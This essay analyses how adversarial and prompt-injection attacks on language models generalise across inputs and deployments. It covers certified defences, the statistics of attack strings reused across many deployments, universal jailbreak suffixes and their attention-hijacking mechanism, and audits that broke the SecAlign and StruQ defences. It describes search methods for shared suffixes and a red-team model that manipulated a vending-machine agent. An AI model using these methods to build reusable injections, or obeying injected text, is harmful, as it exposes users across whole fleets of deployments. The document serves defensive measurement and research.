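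Most of the gap between 1.51% and 39.88% probably reflects how easy the networks are to analyse rather than a gain in robustness. Shafahi and colleagues' network kept 91.6% accuracy under attack, yet the verifier could prove only 0.87% for what appears to be the same design. The verifier is incomplete, so it can fail to prove something true. If the networks are the same, we know only that the real universal accuracy lies between 0.87% and 91.6%.

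CITRUS also certifies slightly less than SABR, which does not assume that the attacker must share one perturbation across pictures, but it gets 63% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 52% for SABR. Even so, a developer who chose CITRUS over universal adversarial training would have to accept wrong answers on more than a third of ordinary pictures to get the proof. The proven figures are averages over groups of five pictures, with one perturbation per group. This favours the attacker, whose perturbation needs to fit only five pictures at a time, so 39.88% is a safe lower bound for a perturbation shared by the whole test set.

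Xu and Singh warn that a universal guarantee could create a false sense of security where attackers can tailor their perturbations. An attacker can tailor a perturbation to one input and still reuse it, as with an altered road sign that many cars pass. A universal certificate would be the wrong guarantee to rely on in that case. It is suited to attacks that add the same pattern to different pictures across deployments.

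### Certificates for language models

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend these methods to models that take a picture and a written prompt and reply in words. They add noise to the picture, collect many replies and have another model judge each reply harmful or harmless. This turns open-ended text into a two-way vote, so the formula for the radius applies. They also calculate that certification needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy samples than earlier work suggested, with little loss.

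The certificate covers changes to the picture while the text stays fixed. An attacker who reuses one adversarial picture will usually combine it with many different requests, and a radius proved for one request doesn't apply to the others.

For text, a natural unit of distance is the number of tokens that the attacker controls. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly keeps a random selection of k tokens from the prompt, discards the rest and takes a vote on whether what remains is harmful. If r of the prompt's n tokens are the attacker's, the chance that a selection contains none of them is

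$$\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With n = 100 and k = 10, this chance is 58% if the attacker controls five tokens but only about 10% if they control twenty. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the attacker's string gets longer, and many products let attackers write long ones.

Erase-and-Check's guarantee has an explicit limit. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains that the method deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If a string of at most d tokens follows a harmful request, one of these versions is the request alone, so the method catches at least as many such requests as the filter would catch without the string. This guarantee holds for every string within the limit, including one that works on many different requests. It does not cover a string of d + 1 tokens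 or a jailbreak that rewrites the request itself.

SmoothLLM has a more fragile guarantee. This defence randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its original certificate assumes that a hostile string always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this to allow a small probability that the string still works. Both versions depend on how the string responds to changes, and the attacker chooses the string. An attacker who plans to reuse a string thousands of times has good reason to spend longer looking for one that survives small changes.

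### Altered copies, estimated radii and statistical error

Companies often change a model before installing it, for example by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware (quantization). A smoothing certificate depends on the original model f's predictions on noisy copies of an input, so it doesn't automatically apply to the altered model.

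The theorem does show how much could be lost. If the altered copy disagrees with f on at most a share η of the noisy versions of x, it still gives the answer A on at least p_A − η of them, and its radius is at least

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \eta)$$

In the earlier example, where σ was 0.5 and p_A was 0.99, disagreement on 1% of the noisy versions reduces the guaranteed radius from 1.16 to 1.03, and disagreement on 5% reduces it to 0.78. A light alteration may therefore do little harm. But η must be measured on noisy versions of that particular picture, and running the altered copy on those versions would be enough to issue a new certificate directly.

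A distance estimated only from failed attacks isn't a certified radius, and the estimate is least reliable when the attack is random noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. They found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of the test pictures in a typical pair. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable pictures, up to twice as long as the adversarial one, and only 0.17% of the pictures were ever misclassified. With random perturbations up to five times as long, the figure was still below 3%.

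Sutton and colleagues also prove, for a simplified classifier, that a perturbation that makes it misclassify one input will probably make it misclassify others in the same category. So the attack that a random test misses may be the kind that an attacker can reuse.

They argue that the same problem makes noise an inefficient basis for certification. The complaint about inefficiency is fair, but it doesn't make the certificates wrong, because smoothing certifies a radius far smaller than the distance the noise moves the image. An ImageNet picture of the usual size contains about 150,000 numbers, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by roughly 194. When 99% of votes at that distance agree, the theorem certifies a radius of only 1.16, and the guarantee applies only to the voting classifier g.

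Each certified radius still has a 0.1% chance of being false. If a seller certifies one picture and relies on the result for 1,000 identical copies of the model, the certificate holds for all of them or for none. If the seller certifies 10,000 different pictures, up to ten of the radii can be expected to be false, and an attacker with their own copy can search for them. With the same 100,000 samples, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify by only about 5%.

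Even when a certificate is true, a perturbation inside the radius can still prevent g from giving an answer. In use, g takes far fewer votes than during certification, and it returns no answer when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius can make this happen often. An attacker who altered a road sign this way couldn't make passing cars misread it, but could leave many of them without an answer.

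## Success rates when many deployments face the same attack

Unlike a certified radius, an attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and it averages over them. The email company's 0.5% therefore doesn't show whether the two emails that worked would succeed against one customer or all 1,000. This matters a lot if attackers send every customer the same email, but hardly at all if they write a new one for each.

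### The same average, a very different spread

Suppose each attack string a has its own chance θ_a of succeeding on a deployment picked at random. Let p be the average of θ_a over a pool of strings. A tester who tries strings from the pool on a typical deployment is estimating p.

Now compare two attackers who do no testing. One draws a fresh string from the pool for each of N deployments, and the other draws a single string and sends it to all N. With fresh strings, each deployment falls with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of compromised deployments H has

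$$\mathbb{E}[H] = Np \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(H) = Np(1-p)$$

With a shared string of rate θ, the attacker breaks Nθ deployments on average. Averaging over the strings they might have drawn gives Np again, so sharing doesn't change the mean. The variance now has two parts: luck in which deployments fall to a given string, and luck in which string the attacker drew. If σ² is the variance of θ across the pool, then

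$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \mathbb{E}[N\theta(1-\theta)] + N^2\sigma^2 = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\sigma^2$$

where the last step uses E[θ²] = p² + σ². The extra term grows with the square of the number of deployments. It is largest when every string works either everywhere or nowhere, because σ² then equals p(1 − p) and the whole variance becomes N²p(1 − p).

If an attack has an average success rate of 1% across 1,000 deployments, it compromises 10 on average, whether the attacker writes a fresh string for each deployment or reuses one string on all of them. With fresh strings, the standard deviation is about 3, so the attacker will almost certainly compromise at least a few deployments but fewer than thirty. The chance of compromising all 1,000 is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. With a shared string that works everywhere or nowhere, the standard deviation is about 99, and the attacker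 has a 99% chance of compromising no deployments and a 1% chance of compromising all 1,000. The company could probably deal with ten hijacked inboxes, whereas a thousand in one morning might ruin it.

Most pools are less extreme, so it helps to have a measure of how far a string's success on one deployment predicts its success on another. Let c be the correlation between the outcomes on two deployments that receive the same string:

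$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

With N deployments and a correlation of c, sharing one string makes the variance 1 + (N − 1)c times as large as it would be with fresh strings. With 1,000 deployments, a correlation of just 0.01 makes it about 11 times as large.

### Choosing a string that works

The 99% chance of compromising nobody assumes that the attacker picks the shared string without testing it. An attacker who subscribes to the email service can try strings on their own mailbox until one succeeds. Each try succeeds with probability p, so the attacker needs 1/p tries on average, or 100 when p is 1%. About 460 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. If each string works on either every customer or none, the one that succeeded will work on all 1,000. Finding a working string first therefore raises the expected number of compromised customers from 10 to 1,000, although the average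 success rate across strings is still 1%.

The same reasoning works for any pool. A string that works on many deployments is more likely to pass the attacker's test, in proportion to its θ. The expected success rate of a string that has worked once is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]} = p + \frac{\sigma^2}{p} = p + c(1-p)$$

If c is zero, a success on the attacker's own mailbox doesn't help predict success on anyone else's, so the attacker might as well have picked an email at random. If c is one, a single success is enough to show that the email will work on the other mailboxes. The company can't estimate c from its own test because it sent all 400 emails to one mailbox.

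Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The test had only one live target, so it can't be used to estimate c, but it shows that practice in simulation can carry over to a live system.

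A low average success rate limits how common the dangerous strings can be. If the average is p, the share of strings that work on at least a fraction t of deployments can't exceed p/t, because a larger share would push the average above p by itself. With p at 1%, at most 2% of strings can work on half of the deployments or more, so a blind search for one takes at least 50 tries on average. The low average doesn't similarly limit the harm an attacker can do after finding one.

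Even the bound on the search applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of attacks as the testers, and skilled attackers have a better pool. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test that randomly combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber threats. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly 6% and 2%. Of 500 attacks that experts had helped to compose, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, or roughly 77% and 46%.

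Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts cover many requests to one model, so they are evidence about users who share a jailbreak for a public chatbot, not about how often one attack email would work in 1,000 different inboxes.

### Strings that work only sometimes

Real attack strings usually work on some deployments and fail on others. Each of the four pools below has an average success rate of 1%, so a blind attacker breaks 10 of 1,000 deployments on average.

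| Pool | Standard deviation with one blind shared string | Chance that all 1,000 fall | Average number broken by a string that worked once in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string works on 1% of deployments | 3 | practically zero | 10 |
| 2% of strings work on half of the deployments, the rest on none | 70 | practically zero | 500 |
| 0.5% of strings work everywhere, the rest on about 0.5% of deployments | 70 | 0.5% | about 500 |
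| 1% of strings work everywhere, the rest on none | 99 | 1% | 1,000 |

The two middle pools have almost the same mean and standard deviation, but a second test account helps an attacker much more in the pool that contains strings that work on every deployment. A string from that pool that succeeds on both test accounts almost certainly works everywhere, and on average it will succeed on about 995 customers' deployments. In the other pool, the best strings work on half of the deployments, so more testing can't find one that works on more than 500.

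A string might work half the time for two different reasons. The model's replies may vary randomly, giving the string a 50% chance each time someone sends it. An attacker who sends each customer five copies would then succeed against about 97% of customers, if the outcomes are independent. Alternatively, half of the customers may have settings that always block the string, so sending more copies wouldn't help. A tester can tell these cases apart by sending the string to the same mailbox several times.

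A deployment's settings can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection tests its model Beam and ten others against one fixed message template, which it plants in something the agent reads, such as an email. The message is written to look like a request from the user to carry out the attacker's goal first. Only the goals and the users' tasks vary, so the result is close to a measurement of θ for a single attack. In 949 tests, the attack succeeded 43.4% of the time against the model Inkling 1T. When Reflection added a short policy to the agent's instructions that it should treat whatever its tools return as data, the rate fell to 1.1%. If half the operators in a fleet of Inkling 1T deployments had added that policy, the same message would succeed against about 22% of the fleet.

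Reflection observed no successful attacks against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but warns that the success rate may not be zero for other attacks or environments. Even for this attack, 949 independent failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, or three customers in 1,000. The tests also weren't fully independent, since they reused 97 user tasks.

### Joint failure in learning theory

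*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a closely related problem in learning theory, in which a person applies for the same kind of opportunity, such as a loan, at k firms. Suppose each firm's model wrongly rejects this person with probability q. If the firms trained their models on independent datasets, all k reject the person with probability q^k. If they all use the same model, that probability is q. With five firms and q = 10%, the probability is 1 in 100,000 for independent datasets and 1 in 10 for a shared model. The paper calls the event that all k models get a person wrong the *conjunctive error*, and examines how small its probability can be when the firms have only one dataset between them.

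Whether training more models helps depends on where the mistakes come from. If the dataset contains nobody like the applicant, training more models on it won't help, because they all lack the same information. The paper proves that in the worst case, reducing the joint error to γ requires an amount of data proportional to log(1/γ). But if the mistake depends on random choices the learning algorithm makes in training, firms can train separate models on the same data with fresh random choices, and at least one will probably judge the applicant correctly.

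The positive result assumes that the algorithm is *pointwise replicable*. This means that if the algorithm makes the same random choices on two datasets from the same population, its predictions about any given person agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. For an applicant with q below one half, the chance that all k models are wrong is then at most

$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, five models all fail at most 0.032% of the time on at least 90% of datasets. Five copies of one model would all fail 5% of the time.

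An attack on a fleet has the same structure. If a blind attacker sends a fresh string to each deployment, all N break with probability p^N. If the attacker sends one string to all of them, that probability is E[θ^N], which is never smaller than p^N and can be as large as p. In both settings, the average failure rate of one system barely constrains the chance that all of them fail together.

However, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold analyse ordinary prediction errors, and their guarantee would not stop an attacker. It holds for a person fixed before anyone draws the data and trains the models, whereas an attacker chooses the input afterwards. If the learning algorithm has an error of at most 1% in 99% of training runs, q could still be one half or more for up to 4% of the population, and an attacker would look for inputs there or outside the population.

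The conjunctive error, the probability that every system fails at once, is also the wrong measure for a fleet of AI deployments. It suits a loan applicant, who needs only one firm to decide correctly, but an email assistant that resists an attack protects only its own user. A guarantee that all 1,000 assistants will almost never fail together still allows an attack that compromises 999 of them.

### Success within k attempts

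Developers now often publish the chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts this chance for indirect prompt injection at 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen.

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table compares this formula with published results for Anthropic's models, including The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and three tests from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 tests ran with extended thinking and without extra safeguards.

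| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 67% of scenarios | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 66% of scenarios | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 per scenario | 31% of scenarios | 9% (11 of 129) |
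| Fable 5.1, injection benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Each scenario in the computer-use test has its own task and tools, so it resembles a deployment. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. The rate in the other 13 scenarios was zero. The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't match the rate in any scenario, and it greatly understates the risk for a customer whose work resembles the weak one.

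The match for Fable 5.1 is not evidence that attempts are independent. Only five of the model's 7,124 runs were successes. When successes are that rare, the rate for fifteen attempts will be roughly fifteen times the rate for one, unless the successes are heavily concentrated in one scenario.

These figures show how success clusters by scenario, but the effect of reusing an attack depends on how success clusters by attack string. Suppose there are 1,000 emails and 1,000 deployments, and each deployment is vulnerable to exactly ten of the emails. The success rate is then 1% on every deployment, and fifteen emails drawn at random will break any given deployment about 14% of the time. Both rates are the same whether all the deployments are vulnerable to the same ten emails or the vulnerabilities are spread out so that each email breaks ten deployments. An attacker who finds one working email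 and reuses it will break all 1,000 deployments in the first case but only ten in the second. Measuring success within k attempts on one deployment therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

If an attacker picks fifteen strings at random and sends all of them to every deployment, the expected share of deployments broken equals the fifteen-attempt success rate, however strongly the outcomes are correlated. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes as covering fifteen different attacks. The rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If customers' deployments resembled the test scenarios, the attacker would break an average of 23 in 1,000 deployments of the Google model,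 or 943 in 1,000 of the Nvidia model. An attacker who tested the strings first would expect to break more.

### Which attacks the published rates average over

Changing the attacks in a test can change the success rate as much as changing the model does. In its July card, Anthropic reported a fifteen-attempt success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5, measured with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it reported 4.8% against Opus 5, measured with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic ran the September test with its general blocking classifiers on, which should if anything have lowered the rate, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain the rise.

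Both tests use a benchmark from Gray Swan that builds on the public contest Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan kept attacks that had transferred well between models, which makes the benchmark more relevant to reuse than a random collection would be. But Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked directly. Attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it, so including the contestants' targets would make comparisons between models unfair. The exclusion is sensible for ranking models, but it leaves out the result most relevant to the email company, whose attackers can tailor their emails to the model its customers use. To judge the risk to a fleet, readers would need not only the 1.0% but also the success rate of attackers who had practised on Fable 5.1. They would also need a breakdown of successes by attack, because one attack that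 worked five times would be much more worrying than five that each worked once.

The Opus 5 tests with 200 attempts per scenario come closer, because they use an automated attacker that learns from experience. Anthropic describes its assumptions as generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. Detection matters much less when attackers practise on their own subscription, but they still won't know how each victim's deployment differs from theirs. How much that protects the victims depends on c. To measure c, these tests would need to send each successful attack, unchanged, to the other scenarios where its goal makes sense.

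OpenAI's results show that the success rate of one kind of attack can be far from the average. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red also found a method called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked on the older GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. If an attacker sent each attack blindly to 1,000 deployments, a rate of 0.05% would compromise an average of one deployment for every two attacks, while a rate just under 10% would compromise almost 100 per attack. The true rate for Fake Chain-of-Thought could be far below 10%, and the method covers many possible strings. To show how well a single reused string can work, OpenAI would need to publish the success rate of the best one across many different deployments.

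The *Beam Model Technical Report* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the *break rate*, the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 200 attempts succeeds. Injection attempts on Beam rarely worked, but a persistent automated search could find one that did in most scenarios. Neither measure shows whether the same injection worked in several scenarios.

An attempt can also be a whole conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's jailbreak rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% when attackers could respond to refusals over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, about 8%. A multi-turn rate doesn't measure reuse, because an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal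 is searching again on every deployment. Testers could measure reuse by replaying successful conversations word for word. An injection hidden in an email has to work without the attacker responding to refusals.

The email company could get a much better estimate with little extra work by setting up 100 trial mailboxes that differ as much as its customers' do and sending each of them the two emails that worked. If one of those emails succeeds in 60 mailboxes, the company should expect it to work against about 600 of its 1,000 customers, whatever the average success rate of the other 398 emails. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 this way. The company would still miss a string that works everywhere if it wasn't among the 400 emails, and an attacker can keep looking for longer.

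## How one string comes to work on many inputs

An attacker can search for an email that works in every inbox by testing each candidate on many different inputs and keeping whichever does best overall. Researchers have built attack strings for text this way since at least 2019.

### Searching for a shared string

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the idea of a universal image perturbation to text. They looked for a *trigger*, a short sequence of words or characters that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when it comes before or after any input from a dataset. Later attacks on chat models and AI agents have the same objective. For n training inputs, the attacker wants the string s that achieves

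$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i \oplus s),\, y_i\big)$$

where x_i ⊕ s is the i-th input with the string added, y_i is the output the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model f is from producing it. For the email company, the inputs could be ten practice mailboxes with different mail and different requests from their owners, and y_i could be a command to forward private messages.

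The string s has no subscript because every input gets the same one. An attacker who tailored a string to each mailbox could exploit details found only in that mailbox. A shared string that relies on a detail of one mailbox gains nothing in the other nine, so the strings that do best on average tend to exploit something all ten have in common.

A string that works on the training inputs may still fail on others, since the attacker chose it for its success on the training inputs. Researchers therefore hold some inputs out of the search, fix the string, and count how often it works on those inputs. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) built three strings of different lengths, each of which worked on all ten training prompts. On 198 held-out prompts, the shortest worked 75.3% of the time and the longest 45.5%, presumably because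 the longest was overfitted to quirks of the ten training prompts.

If the held-out inputs resemble those that customers' deployments will receive, the held-out success rate estimates θ, the share of deployments on which a particular string works.

### The early results and how they have fared

Wallace and colleagues attacked small models that each did a single task. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and a three-word trigger cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. Adding one word made this model label 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first as contradictions. The researchers built the triggers on one set of data and tested them on another.

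They attributed the triggers' success on many inputs to known biases in the dataset, which the trigger words matched. The models had apparently learned to treat certain words as a sign of a particular answer. A word that exploits such a shortcut will work on many inputs, because the model gives too little weight to the rest of the text.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to chatbots. They searched for a *suffix*, a string that a user adds after a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. They built each suffix using 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% of those to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

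The paper became better known for its claim that such suffixes also transfer to commercial models. Its headline transfer figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, so they are a poor guide to how well a single reused suffix works. For GPT-4, the headline figure was 46.9%, while the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests.

The transfer claim has held up less well than the claim about held-out requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. In the title, "universal" means "works on every model", which is called transfer here. They reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but transfer was inconsistent across the open models. Suffixes built on Vicuna and a similar model did not raise the rate of harmful answers for three of the models that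 developers had trained for safety using human or AI preferences between answers.

Those preference-trained models were also hard to attack directly. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. But models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were highly vulnerable, and most suffixes built on them also worked on new requests, including those from collections the search had not used.

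Some of the difference from Zou and colleagues' results may come from how the two teams counted successful attacks. Meade and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful, and they consider the earlier method of matching phrases brittle. Results also depend on luck in the search. Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on two Llama 2 models together, and two of the three produced no harmful answers from either model. An average over search runs measures how reliable the method is, but an attacker can discard the failures and reuse the suffix that worked.

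Another weakness of early strings was that they looked like gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can easily detect them, and describes an attempt to build triggers that read naturally. Most jailbreak research has moved in that direction. In *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, 23 of the 34 listed attacks work only by changing the wording of the whole prompt, and 28 need no access to the target model's weights.

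### Why some suffixes generalise

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) asked what distinguishes a suffix that works on many requests from one that works on few. They used Zou and colleagues' method to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each built for a single harmful request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 requests.

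Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%, although the search had optimized each for only one. So an attacker can get a reusable string without trying to. How well a suffix carries over to other requests depends heavily on the model. In a smaller comparison, suffixes built for one request worked on average on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% to Gemma2-2B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B. The suffixes vary in how universal they are, and even the best Gemma suffixes would fall short of the three-quarters threshold that FAR.AI used.

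The explanation involves *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. When a user sends a message, the chat software adds a few fixed tokens after it, called template tokens, to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model begins its reply from the last of these tokens, so its first words depend on the information that attention has carried there from the earlier text.

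Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply. Almost all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. When the researchers copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones, most of the failed ones succeeded. The suffix therefore seems to work mainly through its effect on the template tokens.

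To measure how strongly a suffix affects the last template token, let Y_i be what token i contributes to the attention output there, and let Y be the sum of all the contributions. Both are vectors, or lists of numbers. The suffix's *dominance* is

$$D = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} Y_i,\; Y \big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The dominance scores of all the tokens in the text add up to 1, so a suffix that scores close to 1 accounts for nearly everything the last token takes in.

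Successful suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of text the researchers tried. In some layers of the model, the suffix accounted for almost all of the output and the harmful request for almost none. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this *hijacking*. It is a plausible reason why a suffix can generalise, because if the start of the reply hardly depends on the request, changing the request should make little difference. The model can still use the request when it generates the rest of the reply.

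The measurements fit this account fairly well. The rank correlation between a suffix's dominance in one of the later layers and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 across 350 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and 0.62 across 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The relationship held even among attempts the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of a successful jailbreak. When the researchers built suffixes to have more dominance, those suffixes also worked on more requests, and the average share for Gemma2-2B rose from 11% to 21%.

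Still, a correlation of 0.55 means dominance explains only about 30% of the variation in how the suffixes rank. The most universal suffixes all had high dominance, but a developer couldn't reliably pick out the dangerous ones from this score alone.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to suppress the effect. As the model processed a prompt, they took the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and cut the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. The method treats every prompt the same way, so it doesn't require identifying attacks. To measure how it affected normal use, they ran AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

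| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rate is 60% for every model because the researchers chose a test set in which 60% of the prompts had already worked. The rate falls by a large amount, while performance in normal use drops by about two percentage points at most. But every suffix in the test came from a search on the unmodified model, so the results apply to an attacker who reuses an old suffix on a modified copy. An attacker who bought access to the modified copy could run a new search on it and might find suffixes that work in some other way.

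This account doesn't extend to attacks in ordinary language. Handwritten jailbreak prompts showed much weaker dominance than the successful suffixes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work. Attacks in ordinary language can still generalise, as Reflection's fixed message did against Inkling 1T. Xu and colleagues suggest that manipulative prompts of this kind succeed because they exploit language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. That seems likely, but it is a much less specific explanation than the one for suffixes, and it doesn't identify a quantity that a developer could measure or suppress.

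### A defence that looked strong until one string broke it

Yang and colleagues audited defences against prompt injection, where a shared string is especially useful because the attacker usually can't see the user's request or the rest of the conversation. They tested two, StruQ and SecAlign, which further train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it reads. Earlier evaluations had reported low or near-zero success rates for attacks on these defences.

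In the main tests, the researchers planted an instruction to print a particular word in the data, followed by a suffix. An attack succeeded if the model's reply began with that word. They compared Zou and colleagues' standard search with a stronger one that had the same number of search steps. For each search they measured success with a separate suffix tailored to each of 50 prompts, and with a single suffix built on ten prompts and tested on the 198 held out. These are the results for models defended with SecAlign:

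| Model | Standard search, tailored suffixes | Standard search, one shared suffix | Stronger search, tailored suffixes | Stronger search, one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 0% | 88% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 3.0% | 96% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 3.5% | 84% | 78.3% |

A single string worked on 75.3% of the held-out prompts for the Llama model, but a developer who tested the model one prompt at a time with the standard search would have measured a success rate of only 12%. The developer might naturally have treated 12% as a ceiling for any reused string because, as with image perturbations, the best shared string can never beat the best tailored ones on the same prompts.

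That rule still holds, but the 12% came from a weak search that missed much better strings. With the stronger search, tailored suffixes beat the shared one by 88% to 75.3%. The defence therefore failed because the attack was stronger, and it would have failed against tailored suffixes too. The more important result for reuse is that the attacker lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, by using one suffix for every prompt.

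The 0% in the Llama row is misleading in a similar way. With no successes in 198 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to 1.9%, but this accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. The interval applies to the one suffix that the standard search produced, and a different suffix could succeed more often.

If 1,000 deployments ran the defended Llama model and received text like the test prompts, the shared suffix would compromise about 753 of them. Yang and colleagues also report the chance that the suffix works on at least one of k different prompts, which is nearly 100% when k is five. That figure is useful to an attacker who needs only one victim, but it doesn't measure the harm to a fleet, because it barely changes after the fifth deployment while the number of victims keeps rising with each deployment added.

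The estimate of 753 assumes that the text is similar. On 500 prompts from a different collection, the shared suffix's success rate fell to 40.0% for Llama but hardly changed for Mistral (88.6%) or Qwen (78.8%). The email company also has to fear much worse than a printed word, such as an agent forwarding private mail, and the success rate for that could be quite different.

The audit's stronger search used intermediate versions of the model that the researchers had saved during the defence's training, which a developer has but an outside attacker normally doesn't. Yang and colleagues argue that the weaknesses are still real. When they used only the model's weights from before and after the defensive training, tailored suffixes still succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. They add that other researchers have since broken the same defences with attacks that a realistic adversary could carry out.

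They also found an attention pattern similar to the one in jailbreak suffixes. As the search progressed, the suffixes drew the final model's attention away from the user's instruction and towards the injected text. This is some evidence that hijacking matters for injections as well. However, they measured this on tailored suffixes and didn't check whether suffixes with a stronger effect worked on more prompts.

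A developer who finds such suffixes before release can train the model on them. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues did this with 30 prompts and then ran the stronger search again on 20 others. The search's success rate fell from 100% to 50%, which still leaves the model easy to break for anyone with an equally good search.

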